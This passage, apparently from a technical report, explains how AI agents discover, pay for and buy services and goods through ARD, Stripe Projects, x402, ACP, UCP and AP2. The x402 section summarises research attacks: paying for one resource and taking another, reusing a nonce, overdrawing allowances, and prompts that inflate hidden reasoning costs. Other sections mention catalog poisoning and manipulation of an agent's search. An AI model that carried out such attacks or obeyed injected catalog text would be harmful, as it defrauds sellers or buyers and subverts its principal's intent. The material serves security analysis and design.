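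ARD deliberately leaves ranking and business models open, so a registry's operator can favour its own products or sell the top position without breaking the standard. In version 0.5, a search response has no field for marking a paid placement or explaining a rank. Each registry also calculates its own scores, so a 95 from one isn't necessarily better than an 88 from another. In "auto" mode, the operator that merges the results decides how to compare them.

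A shared interface makes it easier to leave a bad registry, since a client can switch to another or query several at once. But users are unlikely to notice when a good supplier is missing from the results.

### Private registries, allow-lists and pinned versions

The designers see an operator's control as a benefit when the operator is the user's employer. In the project's introduction, they describe a single discovery point that shows employees' agents only approved resources. Procurement and security decisions then determine what an agent can find.

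GitHub's agent finder, which launched with ARD, implements part of this idea for Copilot. A user describes a task, and the service returns ranked matches from a registry the user chooses, either GitHub's curated public catalog or a private one. It is not entirely clear from the launch texts whether the user or Copilot makes the final decision. GitHub (2026) describes a ranking that helps users decide what to install, but also writes that Copilot can find the right capability on its own. Microsoft describes Copilot discovering and calling resources while it works. ARD has no rule about human approval, so it allows either approach.

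A private registry hides unapproved services but doesn't block them. An agent could still find a server's address on a web page and connect to it. An allow-list addresses this by limiting agents to the servers an organisation permits. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* explains that an organisation can forbid MCP servers altogether, permit any server, or permit only those in a chosen registry. GitHub enforces the policy through each user's Copilot licence. Microsoft describes the policy as a control on MCP servers, but agent finder also returns skills and other agents, which an organisation would need to restrict separately. Because the policy is tied to Copilot, it also wouldn't restrict an employee who uses a different AI product.

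Google offers a broader set of controls in its Agent Registry, a hosted product for companies. The product checks trust manifests and enforces rules on where agents may send network traffic. Those rules apply however an agent learned of an address, so they can block a connection, whereas a private registry can only leave the address out of its results. Agent Registry also pins tools and specifications to a fixed version. This helps with the problem, described earlier, of an operator changing a server's tools after someone has approved it. For a remote server, though, pinning fixes only the description that the company approved, and the operator can still change what the program does. Google announced these features in June alongside ARD, and promised built-in support for the standard "in the coming months".

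These controls bring back some of the manual work that ARD was meant to remove. Amazon Web Services, which gave feedback on the standard, requires publishers to submit entries to its AWS Agent Registry for approval. A curator reviews each entry before agents can find it, according to a company post reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*. One review can serve a whole company, so this is less work than having every employee vet tools alone. But it resembles the hand-edited directories that Microsoft considers too slow, and new services will be missing until a curator approves them. People with no employer to curate a registry have to choose between a public operator's selection and an open index in which anyone can publish.

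## Specifications for acquiring cloud services and paid APIs

An agent that finds a resource through ARD may still need an account, an access key or money, and a person has usually had to get these. Two designs now handle most of the remaining steps. Stripe Projects, from the payments company Stripe, lets an agent open accounts with cloud companies and buy their services. x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a single web request without any account. With either one, an agent can start using a resource a few commands after finding it.

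### From no account to a deployed website

Cloudflare, which hosts websites and sells domain names, launched the account-opening protocol with Stripe on 30 April 2026. Cloudflare (2026) explains that coding agents could already build software but needed an account, a way to pay, and an API token to put it online. An API token is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to prove it has permission.

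Suppose the concert organiser asks a coding agent to build a website for her show and put it on a new domain. She has a Stripe account but has never used Cloudflare. The work then runs as follows:

1. She installs Stripe's command-line program with the Projects plugin, signs in to Stripe and starts a project.
2. The agent runs a command that returns the catalog, and chooses services from it.
3. The agent runs a second command to add each service. The one for buying a domain name is cloudflare/registrar:domain.
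4. Stripe attests to Cloudflare that the request comes from this signed-in user. Cloudflare finds no account under her email address and creates one.
5. Cloudflare returns an API token to Stripe's program, which stores it where the agent can use it.
6. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare charges for the domain. The agent never sees her card number.
7. The agent uploads the website, which goes live on the new domain.

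If a user already has a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks them to approve the agent's access through OAuth, the standard way to let one service act in another. Creating a new account therefore takes less human effort than using an existing one.

The catalog lists each provider's services with their categories, plans and prices, which providers supply as JSON. Stripe fetches each provider's list every ten minutes to keep prices current, according to *Stripe* (Mestci, 2026), an account of a talk by the company's product lead. The catalog is small compared with the MCP Registry. It lists a little over 60 providers, all of which have built the interface that the protocol requires.

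Cloudflare argues that a long list of cloud products overwhelms people but gives an agent exactly the context it needs, so a user doesn't have to know which companies offer what. Stripe instructs agents to check the Projects catalog first when a user needs a database, an email service or a language model, and not to tell the user to sign up manually. An agent that follows these instructions will rarely consider a supplier outside the catalog.

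Accounts and credentials the agent acquires this way can remain after the task ends. The new Cloudflare account belongs to the organiser, and its connection to her Stripe account stays active until she removes it. Stripe's program also writes the credentials to a plain-text file on her computer, and removing a service later doesn't delete them from that file.

### Which steps still need a person

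Cloudflare's announcement says that a human must accept its terms of service but that the process otherwise requires no human steps. That holds only for someone who has already set up Stripe. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* counts four remaining human actions: logging in to Stripe, accepting terms, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code. The last has nothing to do with acquiring services. Stripe's current documentation gives a fuller picture of the others:

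| Step | What the person does | If nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe login | Signs in through a browser | The agent has to stop and wait |
| Existing provider account | Approves access on the provider's site | The agent waits, unless the person linked the account beforehand |
| Provider's terms of service | Accepts them | A command option can accept them without a prompt |
| First payment method | Enters it once | The agent can use only free plans |
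| Later purchases | Nothing further is necessary | The agent can buy up to the spending limit |

Stripe advises users to sign in, link their accounts and add a payment method before the agent starts, so that no browser window interrupts it. After that, the agent can choose suppliers without anyone reviewing the choice beforehand.

The option to accept terms without a prompt weakens the human step that Cloudflare presents as firm. Under Stripe's developer terms (Stripe, 2026), deciding to provision a service counts as accepting the provider's terms, so an agent can bind the user to a contract the user hasn't read. The user is also responsible for everything the agent buys, including purchases that exceed its authority or result from a hallucination, unless Stripe's own technical error caused them. Stripe states that it does not screen or audit the quality or security of providers' services.

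### The spending limit

At launch, Stripe capped an agent's spending at $100 a month with any one provider. Stripe enforces the cap by creating a separate payment token for each provider, and a charge above the token's limit fails. Prisma, a database company in the catalog, checks a plan's price before upgrading a customer and rejects the upgrade if it would exceed the limit. Prisma also counts charges for extra usage against the cap.

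The default monthly limit may have changed. Kernel, which sells cloud browsers, tells agents that the limit is "often" $50, too low for its own $200 plan. In June, Stripe began letting users set a different limit for each provider, according to Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. A general limit still applies to each provider separately, so it doesn't cap total spending.

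InfoQ quotes the developer Patrick Hughes, who imagines an agent that gets stuck in a loop and spends $400 overnight on a $5 task. The launch limit would have stopped the spending at $100 if one provider made all the charges. It would not stop an agent from buying the wrong thing at an ordinary price. A commenter quoted by InfoQ noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc.

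Banna also announced separate environments for development and production, with agents working in development unless told otherwise. This helps keep an agent away from a live product's credentials, but the agent can still incur charges in development. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* warns that a resource labelled "dev" can be real infrastructure with real charges.

### Changes since the launch

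Stripe's newer Provisioning API lets companies use the same system to offer cloud services inside their own products. Stripe is testing it with selected companies, under a version dated 18 November 2026. Its guide sets much stricter rules than the command-line product does. A platform must get fresh approval from the user before it creates or changes a resource, connects a provider or raises a limit. It must also reload the catalog just before each purchase, and ask the user for approval again if the price or terms have changed.

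To address catalog poisoning, the guide also treats providers' descriptions and terms as untrusted data. A platform may use them to explain the options, but must not let them override its instructions, bypass approval or trigger requests. Coding agents must not call the API directly. These rules are sensible, but each platform has to write the software that enforces them. Users of the command-line product can still give an agent the commands and let it work unsupervised.

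Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (19 June 2026) announced that an agent can put a program online without anyone signing up. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain the mechanism in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. When an agent tries to deploy without credentials, Cloudflare's command-line tool prints a message telling it to try again with the option "--temporary". When the agent does so, Cloudflare creates an account, issues a token and gives the agent a link that a person can use to claim the account. If nobody claims it within 60 minutes, Cloudflare deletes it.

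The example prompt in their post tells the agent not to ask questions. The agent learns of the offer from the output of a tool it was already using, without searching a catalog. Its principal may never have heard of temporary accounts. The stakes are low because the account is short-lived and has no customer to bill, but if the agent doesn't pass on the link, the principal may never know that the agent rented anything.

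### Paying for one request with x402

Stripe's design depends on a known user with an account, while x402 needs only a wallet, software that holds the private key to money on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The protocol uses the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which had long gone unused. Buyers mostly pay in USDC, a digital token that Circle issues and pegs to the dollar.

Suppose Acme charges a tenth of a cent for a forecast, the price in one of x402's own examples. The exchange runs as follows:

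1. The agent requests the forecast without paying.
2. Acme's server replies with code 402 and a price list in JSON. Each option names a token, a blockchain, an amount and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet picks an option and signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that address. The authorisation has an expiry time and a nonce, a number that the blockchain will accept only once.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
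5. Acme forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, which checks the signature and the wallet's balance.
6. Acme's server prepares the forecast.
7. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, and Acme sends the forecast once the transfer has gone through.

The agent has no password or access key at Acme. As Circle puts it, "the payment is the authentication". An agent doesn't need to obtain credentials for any service that accepts x402, which removes the step that stopped the organiser's agent earlier.

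This is the "exact" scheme, in which the buyer signs for a fixed price. A second scheme, "upto", suits services whose cost depends on the work done, such as answers from a language model. The buyer signs for a maximum, and the seller deducts the actual charge afterwards. Sellers may also swap the last two steps, and some deliver before they are paid. Letting sellers choose the order causes several of the problems described below.

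x402 has no direct counterpart to Stripe's monthly cap. In its sample code, the agent's program holds the wallet's private key, so the agent can spend up to the wallet's full balance unless the developer sets a lower limit.

### How a payment puts an endpoint in the Bazaar

An agent still has to find Acme. In September 2025, Coinbase opened the Bazaar, a searchable catalog of x402 services. Its aim, according to Coinbase's *Introducing x402 Bazaar* (2025), is for agents to find, use and pay for new services without human intervention or extra prompting. Coinbase presents the absence of a person as the main benefit, whereas the MCP specification recommends that a person be able to deny a tool call.

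To list its endpoint in the Bazaar, Acme adds a description of it to its payment software, including the inputs it takes and an example of its output, and chooses Coinbase as its facilitator. There is no registration form. According to Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*, the facilitator reads this description when it handles a payment, and adds the endpoint to the catalog after the first payment settles. Checking a payment without settling it isn't enough. The buyer's payment message must also name the resource, and the sample input must match the format Acme declared. An endpoint that has had buyers drops out of the results after 30 days without activity.

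This solves some of UDDI's problems with little effort. An endpoint has to work well enough to take a payment before it can appear, and abandoned ones disappear without anyone removing them. But the only entry requirement is one payment, which the seller can make from a second wallet and get most of the money back.

Search results depend on two things. The first is relevance, which Coinbase judges by matching both the words and the meaning of a query against the entries. The other is a quality score that combines four signals:

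- how many distinct buyers the service had in the last 30 days
- how many payments it received in that time
- how recently anyone used it
- how complete its description is

Coinbase recalculates the usage figures every six hours and returns at most 20 results per search. Its documentation is inconsistent about what the agent sees. The main page describes only the final order of the results, while *Discover services (Bazaar)*, Coinbase's guide for buyers, also describes a field with each service's recent calls and unique payers.

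Coinbase runs both the payments and the catalog, so it has usage data that a new ARD registry lacks. But a payment count includes payments from both satisfied and disappointed buyers, and a seller can inflate it by paying itself from many wallets unless Coinbase filters out those payments. A high rank also attracts more buyers, which helps preserve the rank. Measurements of how much agents actually use the Bazaar are discussed later.

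x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* explains that the entry format is open and that any facilitator, not only Coinbase, may run its own catalog, as PayAI does. An agent that searches one catalog sees only the services registered through that facilitator. The page's sample code for buyers downloads a list of services, keeps those that cost less than ten cents and pays the first one left. The code is only a demonstration, but an agent that used it unchanged would choose suppliers by price and list position alone.

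Coinbase added a more polished catalog in April 2026. *Introducing Agentic.Market* (Prince and Organ, 2026) describes a public website with prices, call volumes and integration guides, and an MCP connection that gives agents the same data. The catalog draws on the thousands of services in the Bazaar, but Coinbase has selected 70 of them, written clearer descriptions and sorted them above the rest. The ranking therefore reflects Coinbase's editorial choices, although Prince and Organ call the site a neutral hub. Coinbase's own trading service is among the examples they list.

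### Screened catalogs and automatic payment

Circle runs a more selective catalog for the same protocol, with over 600 services. Sellers submit a service for review, and Circle lists it only after approval. Circle then continuously checks each seller's payout wallet against sanctions lists and tests whether the endpoint responds, removing services that fail. These checks protect a buyer from paying a sanctioned party or a service that doesn't respond, which matters to a company's compliance department. A lawful, responsive service with bad forecasts would still pass them.

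| | Stripe Projects | Coinbase's Bazaar | Circle's Agent Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Providers that build Stripe's interface | Any endpoint with a valid description, after one payment through Coinbase | Sellers that Circle approves |
| What the agent obtains | An account and credentials, which last | One response per payment | One response per payment |
| How the seller knows the buyer | Stripe attests to the user's identity | A signature from a wallet | A signature from a wallet |
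| Checks on sellers | Stripe disclaims any screening of quality or security | Format of the entry; recent use | Review before listing, sanctions checks, uptime |
| Limit on spending | Monthly cap per provider | Wallet balance, or a lower limit from the developer | Wallet balance, or a lower limit from the developer |

Amazon Web Services has connected the Bazaar to AgentCore, its product for running agents. According to AWS's *Coinbase Bazaar via AgentCore Gateway*, a developer can add the Bazaar as a source of tools from a menu, without credentials, to give an agent access to more than 10,000 paid tools. Once the developer has also set up a payment account and installed a plugin, AgentCore pays automatically whenever a tool returns code 402. AWS's sample program has an agent search for paid weather APIs, the same task the concert organiser's agent has.

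Unlike the curated AWS Agent Registry, the Bazaar lets a developer open an agent, with one decision, to thousands of sellers that nobody at the developer's company has looked at.

x402 also has competitors. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo Labs have produced the Machine Payments Protocol. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, place it in the same family as x402, as a protocol that negotiates payment through the 402 response, and find that x402 has by far the most traffic. Stripe supports x402 as well, so its own protocol is an addition and not a boycott. Other members of the family concern purchases from shops, where a signed mandate from the shopper matters more.

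Cloudflare is now involved in both designs. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) reports that in August the company introduced tools that help agents on its platform make purchases. Grigera Naón's *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (2026) describes a gateway for sellers that charges agents a small USDC fee for each use of an online service. At the end of September, the gateway was in a closed test for buyers and sellers in the United States. An agent could eventually rent hosting, hold money and buy data through Cloudflare alone.

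### Paying without receiving the goods

An x402 payment proves that a wallet authorised a transfer, but delivery depends on the seller. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the transfer usually becomes final before the result reaches the buyer. A dishonest seller can therefore keep the money and send nothing, and a server crash between the two steps also leaves the buyer with nothing. The loss on one forecast is trivial, but an agent may make thousands of such purchases from sellers it has never dealt with.

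The seller has the opposite problem. It does the work on the strength of the facilitator's check, and the buyer's money can be gone by the time the transfer reaches the blockchain. Ling and colleagues tested how buyers could exploit this gap, using Coinbase's official software and a live service run by the company Thirdweb. They found four weaknesses:

- **Paying for one thing and taking another.** The signature covers the seller, the amount, the nonce and the expiry time, but not the resource. In 100 trials out of 100, they signed for one resource and received a different one at the same price. None of the four official software kits reliably checked for this.
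- **Using one payment twice.** Several simultaneous requests can carry the same authorisation and all pass the check before the first one settles. In 50 rounds of 20 requests each, this gave them a second delivery in 6% of rounds.
- **Overdrawing an allowance.** Under "upto", they sent 50 requests at once against a small allowance. The seller completed all 50 and could collect on four.
- **Jamming the till.** Thirdweb's default setup limited settlements to ten a second but let in requests much faster. Of 50 requests in one second, the seller served all 50 and collected on five.

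Most of these attacks cheat sellers, but a variant of the third can hurt buyers. An "upto" authorisation has no nonce for each call, so someone who intercepts it can reuse it until the allowance runs out. A $1 allowance for a one-cent service would pay for up to 99 calls that the buyer never made. The replay succeeded in all ten trials.

The risk to deployed services is harder to judge. Ling and colleagues surveyed all 24,875 resources then in Coinbase's catalog and found that 38% of hosts offered several resources at the same price, which is the precondition for swapping one for another. They didn't attack those hosts, so the figure measures exposure rather than actual theft. Only 39 resources in the catalog used the "upto" payment scheme.

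Some of the repairs are straightforward: including the full request in the signature would stop substitution, and having the facilitator lock each nonce on receipt would stop double use. For work of uncertain cost, Ling and colleagues recommend that the seller finish the job, collect the money and only then deliver the result. This protects the seller but leaves the buyer at risk, because the buyer always pays before delivery, the order that Li and colleagues object to. As long as payment and delivery are separate steps, neither can come first without putting one side at risk.

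A402, a design by Li and colleagues, ties payment to delivery. The buyer's money first goes into a deposit that neither side can take alone. The seller's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The buyer's side then supplies an incomplete signature for the payment. Completing the signature requires a secret, and the completed signature reveals that secret to the buyer. If the secret also unlocks the result, the seller can't take the money without delivering the result. Speed is not the obstacle, since the prototype handled 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about a third of a second.

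A402 is hard to adopt because sellers would have to run their services on special hardware, and buyers would have to know which program they want it to run. Even then, A402 guarantees only that the agreed program ran and that its output arrived. If Acme's program makes up its forecasts, the hardware will still certify that the program ran correctly.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) covers the whole sequence from discovery to delivery, including manipulation of the agent's search before any payment begins. Such manipulation can lead the agent to pay a seller it should never have picked, which is a loss even if the payment itself works correctly.

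### Charging for work the buyer can't see

Many paid services now run on language models that reason before they answer. The model produces hidden "thinking" tokens (chunks of text) and then a visible answer. The seller pays to produce both, but the buyer receives only the answer. Ling and colleagues proved that no price based on the answer alone can be fair to both sides.

Take one visible answer. Depending on how much the model thought, producing it may have cost the seller as little as C_min or as much as C_max. The seller has to set a single price P for it. An honest buyer whose request needed little thought pays P / C_min times the cost. With a buyer who deliberately provokes long reasoning, the seller's cost is C_max / P times the price. Multiply the two:

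(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min

Lowering the price P helps honest buyers but increases the seller's exposure by the same factor, and raising it does the reverse. P therefore cancels out when the two ratios are multiplied, and at least one of them must be at least the square root of C_max / C_min.

For example, suppose a 100-token answer can require anywhere from zero to 800 hidden tokens, and every token costs the same. The highest possible cost is then nine times the lowest. If the seller charges the lowest cost, a hostile request can cost nine times its price, and if the seller charges the highest, the buyer of an easy request pays nine times its cost. The best compromise is to charge three times the lowest cost, which limits both ratios to three.

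Ling and colleagues estimate that hostile prompts could drive the seller's costs to between 35 and 3,213 times the price, depending on the model. These figures are projections, because they took the amount of hidden reasoning for all ten models from published research. They directly measured only the increase in visible output, on five models, and found that a prompt could inflate it by up to 226 times. Even without an attacker, they found that 15–25% of prompts in collections of real prompts caused more than a fivefold increase in hidden tokens.

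Almost all the AI services in Coinbase's catalog charge a fixed price, with a median of one cent across the services whose costs vary from request to request. A fixed price tells buyers what they will pay and leaves the seller to absorb the variation in cost. But it also gives the seller an incentive to save money by using a cheaper model or cutting the reasoning short, and an agent that sees only the answer may not notice.

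A seller could instead charge for the hidden tokens. The proof doesn't cover this case because it concerns prices based on visible output, but the buyer would have to trust the seller's count. x402's "upto" scheme includes no evidence of how much hidden work a seller did, so a dishonest seller could overstate the amount of reasoning and deduct anything up to the maximum that the buyer signed for. Ling and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could one day count the tokens and sign the total. Until sellers adopt something similar, the signed maximum is the buyer's only firm protection against an inflated bill.

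## Specifications for buying goods from merchants

An x402 payment buys one response from a web service. Buying physical goods takes more steps, because the merchant has to calculate shipping and tax, the buyer has to choose among versions of a product, and the card issuer may want proof that the cardholder agreed. Three standards cover these steps. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) each connect an agent to a merchant's products and checkout. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the principal authorised and works inside a shopping protocol such as UCP.

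Suppose the concert organiser keeps her show outdoors and asks her agent for 200 rain ponchos.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe introduced ACP in September 2025, along with Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now names Meta as a third creator and describes building blocks for product feeds and carts, for checkout, and for delegated payment. Worldline, a payment company, documents the order of events. For the ponchos, it would be:

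1. A merchant supplies a product feed, a structured list of what it sells.
2. ChatGPT shows the organiser some ponchos, and she decides to buy one kind.
3. ChatGPT asks the merchant's server to open a checkout session.
4. The merchant calculates shipping and tax and returns the available options.
5. The organiser confirms the details and picks a payment method stored in ChatGPT.
6. ChatGPT sends the payment details to a payment processor, which returns a token that works only once.
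7. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant to pay for the order.

The last two steps make up the delegated payment. OpenAI kept card data out of the feed and checkout specifications so that merchants can implement both without handling card numbers.

The organiser chooses the product, and therefore the merchant, only from the options ChatGPT shows her, and she confirms the order before paying. Merchants write their own feeds, and at launch OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that merchants had to supply detailed, structured data that the model could interpret if they wanted to be recommended. The seller therefore writes text that helps determine whether a buyer sees its product, as with ARD's sample queries.

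Sellers can also upload their catalogs to Stripe, which shares the products with agents and runs the checkout itself. The customer still confirms the purchase before the agent completes it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from checkout

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI narrowed its use of ACP to product discovery and let merchants use their own checkouts. The organiser can still compare ponchos in ChatGPT, but she now normally pays through the shop's checkout. OpenAI explained in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility" the company wanted for merchants. A spokesperson told Retail Insight Network that purchases were moving to apps inside ChatGPT, where they could happen "more seamlessly". Walmart's app, for example, supports Walmart's own accounts, loyalty scheme and payments. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI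 was concentrating on search and discovery, which users had taken up early.

Weak demand may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision, though OpenAI didn't give it as a reason. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites a March 2026 survey of regular users of AI answer engines in the United States, Britain and Canada, in which completing a purchase was the least common use.

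OpenAI described the March change as an expansion of ACP because it added product discovery. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a third-party guide, lists a stable revision dated 17 April, more than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Stripe's documentation from April and May still covers checkout and delegated payment, so another company could still build an agent that completes purchases through ACP.

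Merchants on Shopify, which runs online shops for millions of businesses, don't have to do anything to start selling through ChatGPT. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) quotes an email to merchants, which said that the channel would launch by default and that buyers could complete purchases inside ChatGPT. In OpenAI's announcement two weeks later, a Shopify executive said that buyers pay at the merchant's own store, which opens in a browser within the app.

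### The Universal Commerce Protocol

Google and Shopify lead UCP, which covers more of the shopping process than ACP originally did and doesn't depend on one chatbot. Under the specification from UCP (2026), each merchant publishes a profile at a fixed address on its domain, /.well-known/ucp. The profile states:

- where and how an agent can connect, for example through MCP or A2A
- which capabilities the merchant supports, such as checkout or discounts
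- which payment methods it accepts, and how to obtain a token for each
- the public keys that verify its signatures

The company running the agent publishes a similar profile and includes its address with every request. For each session, the merchant keeps the capabilities that both profiles list, chooses the latest version they share, and removes any extension whose underlying capability was dropped. In the specification's sample profiles, the merchant supports discounts but the agent's company doesn't, so that agent couldn't use them. If the two sides have too little in common, the merchant can return a link to its ordinary website, where the organiser can buy the ponchos herself.

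UCP lets any agent company with a profile approach any merchant without registering first, which its designers call "permissionless onboarding". Merchants may still refuse, and the specification recommends that they keep a list of approved companies.

As with an A2A Agent Card, the agent must already know the merchant's domain, so the agent or the company behind it usually decides which merchants to consider. An optional catalog capability, which Google announced in March, gives the agent current product information, and the agent or its principal picks from the results.

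To pay, the agent's company gets a token from a service such as Google Pay and sends it to the merchant. A person has to step in when the merchant or bank asks for verification. The merchant returns the status "requires_escalation" with a link, and the agent's company must open that link for the buyer. The specification recommends AP2's signed mandates for an agent buying with nobody present.

That protection is optional. Once both sides agree to use mandates, the merchant must reject an order that lacks them, according to the UCP (2026) page on the extension. But the agent's company can avoid the requirement by leaving mandates out of its profile, unless the merchant refuses to sell without them.

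### Where shoppers can use UCP

UCP has had four releases since January, most recently on 25 August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reports that the August release included breaking changes and features for grocery shopping. UCP's *Announcements* (2026) records that Stripe joined Google and Shopify on the governing council in April, and that engineers from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft joined the technical council. Stripe and Meta therefore take part in both shopping protocols. A draft for hotel bookings came out in September.

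Lumar's *UCP profile* reports that Shopify turned UCP on by default for every store on 17 June, and attributes all of the protocol's measurable adoption to that decision. Most UCP profiles therefore belong to Shopify stores, whose owners may not know they have one.

The products built on UCP are less open than the specification. *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026) reports that merchants in the United States can offer checkout on Google's services only after Google selects them, and that merchants in Canada and Australia must wait until 2027 for access to the relevant settings. Like OpenAI, Google lets merchants keep their own checkouts. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) reports that the cart, which began reaching American shoppers in October, lets them pay inside it or continue to the store's website.

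Shopify also lets agents that work inside a web browser fill in its checkout. They can place the order only after the buyer confirms it (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*).

### What a mandate records

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says AP2 is needed because payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which isn't true when an agent places the order. If the organiser later disputes the poncho order, the merchant needs evidence that she authorised it.

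A mandate is a signed record that provides this evidence. Each purchase has a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it.

When the organiser is present, the merchant first signs the finished order, which lists the items and price. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen in her banking app, then shows her the order and signs both mandates once she approves. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed order, so the checks fail if the agent later changes the ponchos or the price. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the trusted surface from using a language model, because the protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

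AP2's *Agent Authorization* also allows the company that provides the agent to sign for the organiser after obtaining her consent. This is simpler to set up than having her sign with her own key, but the merchant then has to trust that the company really asked her.

The agent, its principal or the surrounding shopping protocol chooses the products and merchants, and AP2 adds a required approval. In the first version, the person had to be present to approve a purchase. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the person is absent.

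### Buying while the principal is away

Suppose the ponchos cost too much today, and the organiser tells her agent to buy 200 if the total falls to $200. She won't be available when that happens. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out how such a purchase works:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order.
2. The trusted surface shows her the conditions. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates. They name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
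3. She leaves. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it builds a cart, and the merchant signs the order.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this particular order and attaches them to the open ones.
5. Her payment provider checks the order against the payment conditions and issues a token.
6. The merchant checks the goods against the checkout conditions and takes the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
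7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary code has to perform all the checks, even if the merchant also uses a language model to talk to customers.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines the first two conditions below, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the rest.

| Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Line items | The acceptable products, by identifier, and how many of each |
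| Allowed merchants | Which shops may fill the order |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money |
| Amount range | The smallest and largest payment |
| Recurrence | How often, and how many times, the agent may reuse the mandate |
| Budget | Total spending across repeated payments |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest date of payment |
| Payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use |
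| Payment initiation providers | Which companies may start the payment |
| Reference | The checkout mandate to which the payment belongs |

Under the item rule, the cart must contain the required quantities and nothing else, so a merchant can't persuade the agent to add anything extra.

The documentation is less consistent about money. It defines the maximum payment in whole cents, so a $200 limit appears as 20000 in the full example. But a shorter example has a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would raise the organiser's limit a hundredfold.

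### What the mandate leaves to the agent

In AP2's full example, an agent buys a pair of limited-edition shoes for $199. The mandates allow one product from one merchant for at most $200 and expire after an hour, so the agent has little to decide except when to buy.

A mandate can be much looser, because the specification makes conditions optional. If the organiser approved only a spending limit, the agent could choose the merchant, the product and the quantity, and the order would still match what she signed. How much unplanned acquisition AP2 prevents therefore depends on which conditions the agent proposes and how carefully its principal reads them.

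The agent also has to turn an ordinary request into product identifiers, and AP2 leaves the method out of scope. If a catalog entry falsely describes a flimsy poncho as heavy-duty, the agent may believe it and put that poncho in the mandate. The agent must describe the planned purchase to the organiser before she approves it, but it may repeat the merchant's false description. She would then authorise the wrong ponchos, even though every signature would be valid.

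Even a correct list leaves out delivery dates, return policies and product quality, because the standard conditions don't cover them. The execution date limits when the agent pays, not when the goods arrive, so ponchos delivered the day after the concert would satisfy the mandate. The conditions also don't require the agent to find the best price, so it could pay $199 for ponchos that another approved shop sells for $120. Experiments described later test how well agents make such choices.

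Developers can define further conditions, such as a delivery deadline, but a merchant or payment provider must reject any condition it doesn't recognise. It can then ask for the principal's direct approval. This default is safe, but a new condition can't help an absent buyer until the companies checking it support it. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The standard conditions cover the amount and quantity, but they cover the location only if the agent can list acceptable seats by identifier before they go on sale. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet a request may ask the user to return and confirm.

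Preventing duplicate orders depends partly on the agent's own software. AP2 forbids an agent from using a mandate for a second order unless the first merchant has rejected it. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests putting the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that checks each order before signing. This check would stop a model from mistakenly placing the same order twice, provided the developer builds it.

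The mandates and receipts can later show what each party approved. UCP's specification describes them as proof that the user authorised "this specific transaction". This is accurate if the user approved the finished order. If the user was away, they prove only that the user authorised the conditions and that the agent judged the order to meet them. AP2 does not settle who bears the loss from a bad choice.

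AP2 is still at version 0.2. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, where two working groups are continuing to develop it. According to UCP's page on mandates, AP2's documents are still inconsistent about which signature methods merchants may use.

### What card networks verify

A merchant may also want to know which agent is using its checkout. Cloudflare led the drafting of Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its web requests so that a website can verify who sent them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on those signatures and also indicates whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a companion to AP2 that lets merchants and card issuers independently check a user's approval.

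Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* advises merchants to let almost any agent browse but to ask for more proof at checkout from agents without card-network credentials. Agents without these credentials include popular open-source ones that people run on their own computers. A verified identity helps a merchant tell a customer's agent from a scalper's bot, but it doesn't show that the agent picked the right product.

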